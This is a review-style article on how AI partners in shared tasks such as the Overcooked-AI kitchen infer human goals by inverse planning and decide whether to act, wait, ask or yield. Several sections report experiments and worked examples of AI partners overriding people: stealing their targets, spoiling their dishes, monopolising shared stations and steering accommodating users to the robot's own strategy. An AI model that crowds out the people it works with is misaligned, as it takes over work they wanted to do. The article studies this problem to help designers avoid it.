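# Human-AI teaming: how AI partners infer human plans, and how they can crowd out the human contribution

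## The shared task, the human's plan and what overriding means

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of groups in which at least one person and at least one AI system work on the same task towards a common goal. Researchers have tried such teams in video games, search-and-rescue simulations, aircraft control, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. The AI system's role can range from offering a second opinion to flying an aircraft, and that role matters a good deal to the person working with it.

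A tool does what its user directs. An adviser makes a recommendation, and the person decides what to do with it. A partner is an AI system that takes its own actions in a task it shares with a person. For example, it picks up a box or edits a paragraph, which changes the situation before the person has agreed to anything. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI whose own actions directly affect the outcome. A person can easily ignore an adviser's bad recommendation, but has to undo or work around a partner's bad action.

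Most research described as human-AI teaming still concerns advice. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies by what each team member did. The AI advised in 32 of them and managed others in two, and in 18 the human's job was to accept or reject its recommendation. The AI carried out physical or simulated movement, such as steering an aircraft or an avatar, in only 17. AI partners that act are spreading in office work too. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes field experiments with agents that see a whole shared workspace and can read, write and edit in it. With a chatbot, by contrast, the human starts every exchange. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that it is still contested whether any such system deserves to be called a teammate.

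### From levels of automation to learned partners

Engineers first treated the division of work between people and machines as a question of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation, from manual control to a machine that acts by itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a separate scale for each function, so a system might be highly automated in gathering and analysing information but barely automated in choosing and carrying out actions. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

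Scales of this kind are still in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over or change its work at any time. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to set how strictly an organisation should govern its agents.

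A level of autonomy measures how much a machine does without asking, not whether the machine and the person get in each other's way. A fully autonomous machine cooking at the far end of a large kitchen may leave a person as much work as they want, while a much less autonomous one that keeps reaching for the same pan as the person will leave them less than they want.

In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers studying human-robot teams came closer to this problem by asking what would make a machine a tolerable teammate. It should be observable, so that others can see its status and intentions, and predictable enough for people to rely on it when they plan their own moves. It should also be directable, which means that teammates can redirect it during the work and it can direct them in turn.

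Those requirements mostly concern what the person can know about the machine and make it do. Learned partners also gain knowledge about the person. *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) describes adaptation as two steps: the system learns something about how this particular person makes decisions, then changes its behaviour accordingly. It may learn the person's goal, their tiredness, their willingness to adapt, or a whole model of how they play. One of the paper's examples, from 2011, is a computer-controlled character in an online game that infers which sub-task the player is attempting and helps with it. But according to *AI as Collaborative Partner* (Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025), much current work still has humans supervising agents that follow orders, with the tasks split so that the two sides barely depend on each other.

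### The two-player game

Researchers who train such partners usually describe the situation as a cooperative two-player game. The game has a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions for each player. Once both players have acted, a transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function turns what happened into a number, which both players receive. A policy is a rule that determines which action a player takes in each state.

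Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write the pair's objective as the expected sum of rewards over time:

J(AI, human) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the AI's action, hₜ is the human's action and R is the reward. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything random. The total is the task score, which is the reward the person and the AI earn together, whoever did the work. The designer looks for the AI policy with the highest average J across the people it might work with. Nobody knows the true distribution of human policies, so designers approximate it using recorded human play or artificial players.

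R returns a single number for the pair. In the usual versions of the game, that number depends on what got done and not on who did it, so a partner trained only on the task score gets the same reward for a result whether the person contributed half of it or none. The partner still needs to predict what the person will do, because an unexpected move can ruin a plan that needs both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to compare this with competition. In the competitive game, an AI that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the person takes the other branch and the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

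The AI partner has to correctly identify the person's intention, which is the goal or sub-task they are currently pursuing and the steps they plan to take towards it. People seldom state their intentions, so the partner can try to infer them by inverse planning, which means working out which goal would make the person's observed actions sensible.

### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

The usual test setting for trained partners is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built and released in 2019. Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20. Each time step, each cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with what is in front of them, for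 example by taking an onion or filling a pot. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 time steps.

The rules are easy, and the floor plans supply the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues used five:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a different part of the job that they can do faster.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, where two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other.
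- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle. Carrying onions around it works, but passing them across is quicker.

One moment of play shows why the human's plan matters. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the floor plan, the best joint move is for the person to add the onion and the AI to fetch a dish and serve. But the person seems about to pick up a dish and serve the soup. An AI cook that assumes its partner will play optimally also goes for a dish, so both try to do the same job and neither fills the pot.

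Overcooked-AI is the standard task mainly among people who build agents. Hughes and Habli counted only two studies that used the game, but they had excluded papers about building AI systems, where one would expect to find it. Results from the game are therefore easy to compare with one another but harder to apply to, say, a hospital ward.

The floor plans also differ in whether the cooks need each other at all. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a solvable task as having required cooperation if none of the available agents could complete it alone. Its standard example is sending a parcel from one city to an address in another that has no airport, which takes a plane to fly between the cities and a truck to drive to the address. When one agent would be enough, adding a second can only improve efficiency, for example by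 finishing the task sooner. Telling the two kinds of task apart is very hard in general (PSPACE-complete), though in a small kitchen one can tell from the position of the walls. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses Forced Coordination as its example of required cooperation and Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything while the other stands idle, as its example of optional cooperation.

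The task score protects the person from being crowded out entirely only when the task requires cooperation, because a partner that ignores the person then scores nothing. Even then, the person's role may be dull, such as handing over onions on demand.

### Three ways to override a person

Overriding means pre-empting, ignoring or undoing what the person was doing or meant to do. Researchers have observed each of its three main forms in experiments.

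Mayer and colleagues had people play a game in which a human and an AI each steer an avatar around a circular arena and collect points by intercepting moving targets. The person clicks on a target, and the avatar sets off towards it. The researchers counted an AI "steal" whenever the AI intercepted a target that the person had started pursuing first. In these cases the person's plan was sound, but the AI reached the target before they did.

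**Carrying on as if the person were absent.** Of the five agents in that study, the "Ignorant" agent, which planned its route as though it were playing alone, had the most steals. Agents can also disregard a person without stealing. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw agents trained with copies of themselves keep to one direction around the loop and collide repeatedly with people coming the other way until the human gave way. Biswas and colleagues counted how often a person did something that the AI cook could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter for it to pick up. In Counter Circuit, four trained agents left between 70 and 98 per cent of these openings unused. In Forced Coordination, where the agents can't make soup without the person, the figure was between 37 and 41 per cent. An onion on a counter is not always an invitation, so some of the unused openings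 may not have mattered, but that doesn't easily explain the gap between the two kitchens.

Yu and colleagues added tomatoes to the kitchen, with one order for a soup of three onions and another for a soup of three tomatoes. Onion soup was quicker to make on that floor plan, and their test agent had trained with partners that all cooked only onion soup. The agent was then paired with a person who preferred tomatoes. It kept adding onions, including to the pot where the person was making tomato soup. This spoiled the half-finished soup, because the mixture matched neither order and was worth nothing.

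The spoiled soup is bad for everyone, so even a designer who cared only about points would want to fix it. A steal can raise the team score, since a fast AI may collect a target that the person would have missed. When targets were scarce in the game of Mayer and colleagues, the Ignorant agent produced the highest average team score of the five agents. In the same study, people's own scores were lowest when they played beside it. So a good team score does not show that the AI left the person's plans alone.

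An observer also cannot identify overriding from the partner's action alone, because it depends on what the person intended. Suppose the AI cook picks up the last clean dish. The AI has pre-empted the person if they were on their way to get that dish, but it has helped them if they were going for an onion and counting on someone else to serve.

### One station or two

A simple calculation shows when an AI partner that maximises the task score will shut the person out. In a 120-second shift, an AI cook makes a soup every 10 seconds and a person makes one every 20. Each soup needs a cooking station, and only one cook can use a station at a time.

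| Kitchen and arrangement | Soups by the AI | Soups by the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station, AI alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| One station, person alone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| One station, strict turns | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two stations, one each | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If the person and the AI strictly take turns at the one station, they make two soups every 30 seconds, or eight in the shift. The AI alone makes 12. An AI partner that maximises the task score will therefore occupy the station for the whole shift, even if it infers perfectly that the person wants to cook.

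There are compromises between these extremes. Each soup the person makes takes up 20 seconds, in which the AI would have made two, so it lowers the team's total by one. If the person makes h soups, the team makes 12 − h. The total is 11 if the person makes one soup, and eight, the same as with strict turns, if the person makes four. More generally, if the person takes p seconds per soup and the AI takes a, each soup the person makes lowers the total by p/a − 1. This reduction grows as the AI gets faster, and would be 19 soups if the AI needed one second per soup.

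With two stations, the AI makes its 12 soups, the person makes six, and each of the person's soups adds one to the team's total. This holds however fast the AI becomes, because its work at one station takes no time away from the person at the other.

Efficiency and human contribution therefore conflict only when the work cannot be separated and the person is slower than the AI. If both cooks had needed 10 seconds, every way of sharing the single station would give 12 soups, so the task score would be the same whether they split the work fairly or one cook did all of it.

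Real tasks fall somewhere between the two kitchens. In the target game, Mayer and colleagues varied where the task fell in that range by changing the number of targets in the arena. With at most five at once, the Ignorant agent's team scored highest, although the team with one of the more considerate agents scored nearly as high. With up to 15, there was usually another target worth chasing, and that considerate agent's team scored the same as the Ignorant agent's or slightly higher (the difference was not statistically reliable). Designers can often change the number of stations, too. Adding a second pot, or a counter across which one cook can pass onions to the other, may help the person more than programming the partner to be considerate.

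## Inferring what the human is trying to do

To stay out of a person's way, an AI cook has to infer what the person will do next, mostly by watching which way they walk.

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions, whereas ordinary planning finds actions that serve a given goal. To do this, an AI partner needs a list of goals the person might have, a way to score each action under each goal, and an assumption about how often people choose badly. Even if one of these is wrong, the partner will still produce an answer that looks precise.

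### From actions to goals

Suppose the kitchen is in state s and the person takes action a. For each goal g on its list, the partner computes Q_g(s, a), the total reward the person could expect from taking a and then pursuing g as well as possible. If g is "fetch a tomato", a step towards the tomatoes has a higher Q than a step away, because a person who steps away has to walk back.

People don't always take the best action, so the partner needs to turn these values into probabilities. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which borrows its formula from physics:

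P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q_g(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b open to the person. An action's probability grows exponentially with its value, so if one action is worth 1 more than another, the person is e^β times as likely to take it. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching the person reveals nothing about the goal. As β grows, the modeled person gets closer to never making a mistake. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

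Bayes' rule combines the person's actions so far:

P(g | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the partner gave to goal g before it saw anything. The sign ∝ means that the partner works out the right-hand side for every goal on the list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This division can hide a serious mistake.

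### Tomato soup or onion soup

A person in the middle of a kitchen is about to make either tomato soup or onion soup, and the AI partner gives each a prior of 0.5. The tomatoes are two steps to the right and the onions are to the left. To keep the arithmetic short, the person can only step right or left. A step right is worth 2 more than a step left if the goal is tomato soup, and 2 less if it is onion soup.

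The person steps right. With β = 1, the probability of that step is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under "tomato" and 0.12 under "onion". Because the priors are equal, the probability of tomato becomes 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. After a second step right, it rises to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

If the partner assumes that people act with β = 0.2, the same two steps raise the probability of tomato only to 0.60 and then 0.69. Each step to the right multiplies the odds on tomato by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and about 1.5 when β is 0.2. With β at 0.2, the person would have to take ten steps to the right to raise the probability to 0.98.

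Now suppose the person is fetching a plate, which is not on the partner's list, and the plates are two steps beyond the tomatoes. The person takes two steps to the right, and the partner gives tomato a probability of 0.98. The person then walks past the tomatoes, taking two more steps to the right, but the probability stays at 0.98. Walking on is now a mistake of the same size under both goals (again a difference of 2), so their relative probability doesn't change.

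The table compares this partner with one that has "plate" on its list and gives all three goals equal priors, with β = 1 throughout.

| Goals on the list | Steps to the right | Tomato | Onion | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, onion | 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | – |
| Tomato, onion | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | – |
| Tomato, onion, plate | 2 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
| Tomato, onion, plate | 4 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 |

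The partner with the short list now has a good reason to fetch a plate itself, so that the plate is ready when the soup is. Even though its calculations are correct, it may well take the plate the person was walking towards.

A designer can catch some cases like this by checking the probabilities before the final division. The third and fourth steps each had a probability of about 0.12 under both goals, or about 0.014 for the pair. When a person's actions are that unlikely under every goal on the list, the list is probably missing a goal.

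### Who is doing which sub-task

Listing what the human might be trying to do takes less guesswork when the recipe is known, because the recipe determines which jobs remain. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used this in an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. Its kitchens resemble those in Overcooked-AI, but the cooks make salads. The cooks cannot communicate, and every sub-task consists of bringing two things together, such as a tomato and a knife, or chopped lettuce and a plate.

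The algorithm keeps a probability for each complete division of labour. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four divisions, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. For each division, the algorithm takes the Boltzmann probability of each cook's actions given the sub-task assigned to that cook, and multiplies these probabilities together. The prior rules out sub-tasks that cannot start yet and favours those that the cooks can finish soon. The algorithm resets the prior whenever a sub-task opens up or ends.

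Each agent then takes the most probable division of sub-tasks and plans its own part. If that division puts both cooks on one sub-task, the agent plans as though a single controller moved them both, which is how the agents come to pass food across a counter. The agent also ignores what it knows of its own intention and judges itself as an outside observer would. This makes it easier for two agents that have watched the same events to settle on the same division.

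Wu and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents. They ran teams of identical agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 time steps.

| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates, but starts with all divisions equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
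| Never lets two cooks share a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Takes its own quickest sub-task and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, most of the advantage came from the prior about which jobs are quick. An agent that didn't learn from its teammate's actions took only about two steps longer, while an agent that learned but started without a sensible prior took 15 steps longer. Learning from teammates' actions mattered more with three cooks, and also in a kitchen completely split by a divider, where neither cook could make the salad alone and the two had to agree on one of three orders of assembly. Agents that didn't learn could get stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, because neither put theirs down.

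Wang, Wu and colleagues' preprint *Too many cooks* (2020) also paired each agent with agents of other types. In these mixed pairs, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the agent without a sensible prior averaged 48.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Bayesian Delegation did help weak partners, though. Two agents that ignored each other took 71.1 steps, and replacing one of them with Bayesian Delegation cut this to 58.9.

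People took part only in a third experiment, in which 60 participants (45 in the preprint) watched six short scenes and moved sliders to show who they thought was doing what. The algorithm's probabilities matched their average judgements more closely than those of the four simpler agents did, with β set to 1.3 to fit the human answers. So the algorithm judges a scene much as a human spectator does, but the study didn't test it with a human partner.

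Computing Q for every goal at every moment takes time, and a cruder cue is sometimes enough. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference*, had a robot share three tasks with a vehicle that a person steered. The robot scored each remaining task by how near the person was and how directly they were heading for it. It then took a weighted average of the new score and its previous belief, instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule would. In simulation, the robot's top choice was the task the person completed next in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The pairs finished 23 per cent sooner than when the robot just went to the nearest task. The simulation had only two human operators, so it provides little evidence about how people differ.

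### What the person is able to do

All of this assumes that the person could have taken the better action. Someone who never touches the onions may want tomato soup, or may be unable to reach the onion shelf. A helpful partner would fetch the onions only in the second case.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, reversed the usual problem by treating the goal as known and inferring the partner's abilities. Their AI describes a partner with a list of yes-or-no entries, ten in their version of Overcooked, such as "can handle onions" and "can chop". After each finished task, the AI draws 500 candidate lists and simulates how the pair would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists whose simulated run resembles what happened, and credits the partner with an ability if more than half of the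 kept lists include it. The simulations replace a formula for the likelihood.

In a household-tidying game with simulated partners, the AI's error in estimating its partner's abilities fell close to zero after five tasks. In Overcooked, also with simulated partners, the AI still got about two abilities in ten wrong. Better estimates barely reduced how often two of the three partner types had to correct the AI's choice of action. The same dish can be made in several good ways, and knowing what a partner can do does not show which way they will choose.

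Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 rounds each, using an interface that blocked certain actions under three different sets of restrictions. When the AI compared each person's play with a single best plan, it got 49, 75 and 46 per cent of the abilities wrong; tossing a coin for each ability would get 50 per cent wrong. When it compared the play with up to 50 different plans, the errors fell to 29, 39 and 27 per cent, which is a large improvement but still a poor estimate. The people who could not handle any vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, so a partner that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about 30 per cent of their abilities.

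A person's ability can also change during the work. Zhao and colleagues describe a robot that measured a person's muscle activity and took over the effort once fatigue passed a set threshold, and a factory scheduler that gave the robot more tasks when the worker's measured performance dropped. Workers may welcome this help on a long shift, but it also leaves anyone who slows down with less to do, whether or not they want that.

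### Inference from speech as well as actions

So far, somebody has had to list the possible goals or abilities in advance. That works when the only options are three soups, but not when a person says they want "a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a large language model to write the list of possible goals. Their system, BALI, keeps a one-sentence summary of what the person has said and done, and uses each to clarify the other. From that summary, the language model proposes dishes the person might be making and scores how well each one fits, adding and dropping dishes as the cooking goes on. In the Italian example, the robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches some. When the person puts it in the pot, pasta becomes more likely still,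 but several pasta dishes remain possible, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white.

Ghose and colleagues report that BALI made fewer mistakes and gave steadier predictions than versions that used only speech or only actions. It also did better than GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue. The tests were mostly simulated, with a small demonstration on a real robot. The person and robot took turns, and each turn was a whole action such as "boil water". The system therefore had far fewer actions to interpret than a partner that watches someone cross a room, and each action revealed more about the person's goal.

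BALI's scores are the language model's ratings of relevance, so a dish with a probability of 0.8 won't necessarily be right eight times in ten. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) stays closer to inverse planning. A person and a robot build something together while seeing it from different sides, and the robot has to infer the person's private target. For each candidate target, the language model generates the actions a person would plausibly take, then compares them with what the person did. The language model replaces the planner that would otherwise compute Q, but the method still uses Bayes' rule. It also requires a list of candidate goals again, so it has the plate problem too.

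Even when people can tell an AI partner what they want, it will probably still need to watch what they do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that a person may state a broad goal and reveal the details through their actions. If the partner had to ask about every detail, working with it would be little better than giving it orders.

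A model may also infer a person's intention but fail to use it. Tests of whether language models understand other minds often consist of questions about a story. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* that correct answers to such questions do not show that a model can use the same judgements in a later task. They modified household and calendar-scheduling tasks so that the participants had different information, then checked the model's beliefs, decisions and execution separately. A model that assumes everyone knows what it knows may fail to send a message its partner needs. In the kitchen, a language model might correctly answer that the person wants the last clean dish but still pick it up.

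### Ambiguous steps and mistaken ones

If an action is equally likely under two goals, observing it doesn't change their relative odds under Bayes' rule. This is often true of early actions, such as chopping vegetables, which is a sensible start to both a salad and a stew. In one of Wu and colleagues' scenes, a cook moves to put a chopped tomato on the counter, perhaps to pass it to the other cook for plating, or to free their hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, the first explanation is clearly better.

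Fang and colleagues measured how much ambiguity reduced a robot's accuracy by having their operators behave in different ways. When the operators moved rationally, the robot's top choice was right in 90.6 per cent of cases. When they followed an ambiguous pattern, this fell to 70.7 per cent. A partner could wait for a clear sign, but by then the person may have already done the part it could have helped with.

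An AI partner can make a person's goal easier to infer by choosing its own actions carefully. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) used a cooking task with 30 recipes in which each action can happen only once. The robot picks actions that are useful for many recipes, which leaves the person with the ones that tell the recipes apart. The method is ingenious, but it also means the robot determines which part of the work the person gets.

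Mistakes are harder to deal with than ambiguity, because the partner has to assume in advance how often people will make them. Suppose the people in the soup kitchen behave as if β were 0.2, but the partner assumes 1. After one step to the right, it gives tomato a probability of 0.88 instead of the correct 0.60, so it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time rather than the 12 per cent it predicts. After two steps, it will be wrong 31 per cent of the time rather than the predicted 2 per cent. If the partner instead assumes too low a β, it takes longer to commit to a guess but is less likely to override the person.

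No value of β can fix every mismatch, because the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent, whereas people make them in runs. Someone who hasn't noticed the nearer crate of tomatoes will take five steps towards the farther one, and the AI partner will count each step as a separate piece of evidence.

The assumption of perfect play can fit people badly, as the human games recorded by Tisnikar and colleagues show. With a single best plan as the standard, the AI usually found fewer than ten simulated rows close enough to a person's play to keep. With many plans allowed, it had kept between 120 and 175 after five tasks. Some designers still assume perfect play for simplicity. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* states that its method assumes people always act rationally, make no mistakes and do not change the task.

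### When the person changes their mind

Bayes' rule as given above treats the goal as fixed, so old evidence counts as much as new. If the person changes goals, the partner keeps helping with the old one, and does so for longer the more steps the person had taken towards it. Suppose the person in the soup kitchen takes five steps towards the tomatoes, remembers that a guest dislikes them and turns back for the onions. With β = 1, the partner must see five steps towards the onions to return to even odds, and a sixth before it gives the onions a probability of 0.88.

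One remedy is for the partner to assume that the human has a small chance of changing plans at each step. With a 5 per cent chance, the first step to the left cuts the probability of tomato from 0.99 to 0.69, and the second raises the probability of onion to 0.78. The drawback is that a single careless step also shifts the partner's belief much further than it would without this assumption.

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues object that filters of this kind rely on recent actions and don't identify which earlier ones still matter. If the person drops a salad for a stew, the chopped vegetables are still useful, but the dressing probably isn't. Their robot keeps several candidate subsets of the person's past actions and checks each one against a library of recipes. If no subset fits any recipe once the newest action is added, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes.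 It then looks for a new explanation, first discarding the past actions that few recipes share.

This is similar to the check that would have caught the missing plate, since it tests whether any goal fits at all, not only which fits best. The researchers report that their robot settled on the new goal faster than three earlier methods, two of which assume that goals never change. But if the old and new recipes overlap enough, some subset will still fit and the robot will not detect the switch. If a person picks up the chocolate by mistake, the robot may treat it as a change of plan.

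### When the person is reacting to the partner

A person who shares a kitchen with an AI cook also watches what the AI does. If the person wants tomato soup but the AI reaches the tomatoes first, they may turn left and use onions instead. An AI that ignores its own influence on the person will treat those two steps to the left like any others. It will assign a probability of 0.98 to the person having wanted onion soup all along, even though it caused them to change their plan.

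Zhao and colleagues describe how this happens. The robot's actions change the state of the world, and the new state changes what the person decides. The partner's model of the person therefore has to include what the partner has just done. If someone who wanted tomatoes but found them taken would also step left with a probability of 0.88, then the step is not evidence of what they wanted, and the probability that they wanted tomatoes should stay at 0.5. To work this out, the partner needs to predict how people respond when it gets in their way, which is harder than predicting how they walk to a shelf.

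The same problem affects how researchers score these systems. Fang and colleagues could not see what their operators intended, so they counted the next task a person completed as the intended one. This is a reasonable approximation when nobody interferes. But if the robot takes the task a person was heading for and the person does another instead, the scoring method counts the second task as the one they originally intended.

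People also differ in how readily they give way. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa that estimates how willing a person is to adapt to the robot, and uses this to decide whether to guide them towards a strategy the robot rates as better. In a user study, people were more likely to adapt to this robot than to one trained by swapping roles with a human. The estimate can spare a stubborn person a pointless struggle over who goes first, but it also lets the robot insist on its own strategy when the person is accommodating.

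## Deciding whether to act, wait, ask or yield

An AI cook that is 88% confident the person plans to make tomato soup still has to decide whether to fetch the tomatoes, leave them to the person or ask. The decision depends on that probability and on how much a right guess would help or a wrong one would hurt.

Suppose correct help is worth 10 points. Wrong help costs 15, because the person has to stop and undo it. Waiting is worth 0. Asking costs 2, since it interrupts the person, but the partner then knows the goal and can help correctly. If p is the probability that the partner's best guess is right, the average value of each choice is:

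Act = 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

Wait = 0

Ask = 10 − 2 = 8

Acting beats waiting when p is above 0.60, and beats asking only when p is above 0.92. In the soup kitchen, the person's first step towards the tomatoes raised p to 0.88 and the second to 0.98, so the partner should ask after the first step and act after the second.

| p | Act | Wait | Ask | Best choice | Best choice if it cannot ask |
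|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.5 | 0 | 8 | Ask | Wait |
| 0.88 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Ask | Act |
| 0.98 | 9.5 | 0 | 8 | Act | Act |

Right help and wrong help differ by 25 points, so a question that reduces the score by c points is worth asking whenever 25(1 − p) is more than c. If the person had to put down a hot pan to answer, and this took off 4 points, the partner should act without asking when p is 0.88. Unreliable answers also make asking less attractive. If the partner mishears one answer in ten and acts on what it heard, asking is worth only 5.5 points.

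These thresholds are no better than the probabilities that go into them. A partner that overestimates how carefully people act may give its guess a probability of 0.98 when such guesses are right only 69 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. It would then act on an expected score of 9.5 points but average only about 2.3.

### When the person would rather do it

The points so far have covered only the soup. Suppose the person also values doing this step themselves at 12 points. Correct help still brings 10 points but takes away those 12, a net of minus 2, so the partner should leave the step alone even if it is certain about the goal. Asking which soup the person wants isn't useful, because the answer could only lead to help they would rather not have.

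In practice the partner won't know whether the person feels this way. Suppose it is certain about the goal and assigns a probability q to the person wanting to do the step. Acting is then worth 10 − 12q on average, which stays above zero until q reaches 0.83. The partner would therefore take over even if there were an 80 per cent chance that the person wanted to do the step.

It wouldn't ask permission first, either. Asking loses 2 points, the same amount the person loses from unwanted but correct help, so asking can never be better than just acting. Asking would sometimes be better if the person's preference were stronger or the penalty for asking were smaller. But a partner trained only on the task score doesn't count the 12, so a designer who wants it counted has to change the objective.

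A robot can also decide when to yield using a much simpler rule. Fang and colleagues paired a robot with a human-driven vehicle. The robot changes its target only if it isn't already close to it and its top guess about which task the person is heading for has a probability of at least 0.5. If that task needs both of them, the robot goes there too and waits up to five seconds if it arrives first. If one of them can do the task alone, the robot leaves it to the person and takes the nearest other task.

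On real machines, this rule reduced the average time to finish to 20.6 seconds, from 27.6 with a robot that always went to the nearest task. The human's vehicle also travelled 18 per cent less. That is useful in a rescue, but the rule is designed to avoid duplicated work and does not account for which tasks the person would like to keep.

### Mixing two sets of commands

In what roboticists call shared control, a person and a computer steer the same robot arm. They have to settle on one movement many times a second, so neither can yield by going somewhere else, as a kitchen partner can.

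Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, treat the problem as a weighted average:

next position = (1 − α) · U + α · P

U is the position the user has commanded, and P is the position the robot predicts the user wants. The weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. If the user's command would move the hand 10 centimetres forward and the robot's prediction would move it 10 centimetres to the right, an α of 0.5 moves it 5 centimetres forward and 5 centimetres to the right.

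Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on the robot's confidence. One simple measure of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which the robot has no confidence. With a cut-off of 50 centimetres, a hand 20 centimetres from the predicted object gives a confidence of 0.6. The designer then decides how α responds to confidence. Timid assistance keeps α low even when the robot is confident, while aggressive assistance lets it grow large even when the robot is unsure.

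In one study, eight people steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies. The table always held two objects, and the researchers told each person to grasp the farther one, so a robot that guessed the nearest object would start out wrong. People preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but were split on easy ones.

This helps to explain two earlier results that seemed to conflict. People facing a complicated movement problem in simulation preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest, while people grasping objects preferred manual control. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) point out that autonomy was much more efficient in the first case, whereas the two modes took about the same time in the second. People seem willing to give up control when autonomy is much faster. Eight participants are too few to measure how much faster it must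 be, and the answer probably varies from person to person. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the right balance depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

Their 2012 paper also proves that, with blending, some command will almost always move the arm. The exceptions are when the robot opposes every command in exactly the proportion that cancels it, or takes full control and stands still. Even when the arm moves, it may not go where the user wants.

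Averaging can also combine two safe paths into an unsafe one. If a person steers left around a vase while the robot predicts a path around the right side, the average of the two goes straight into the vase.

### Help that suits several goals

Blending, as described above, starts by settling on a predicted goal. A robot that gives one cup a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49 pulls towards the first. Another method, hindsight optimisation, keeps all the goals in the calculation and chooses the action with the best average:

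a* = argmax_a Σ_g P(g) · Q_g(s, a)

To infer the human's goal, the robot already computes Q_g(s, a), the value of action a in state s under goal g. For each action, it multiplies the value under each goal by that goal's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

This often favours actions that are useful whatever the person wants. Suppose both soups need a dish, and fetching one is worth 4 points in either case. Counting only this piece of help, the tomatoes are worth −2.5 points on average at p = 0.50, so fetching the dish is better, and it remains better until p reaches 0.76. A partner that had to choose one soup before acting would either wait or risk helping with the wrong one.

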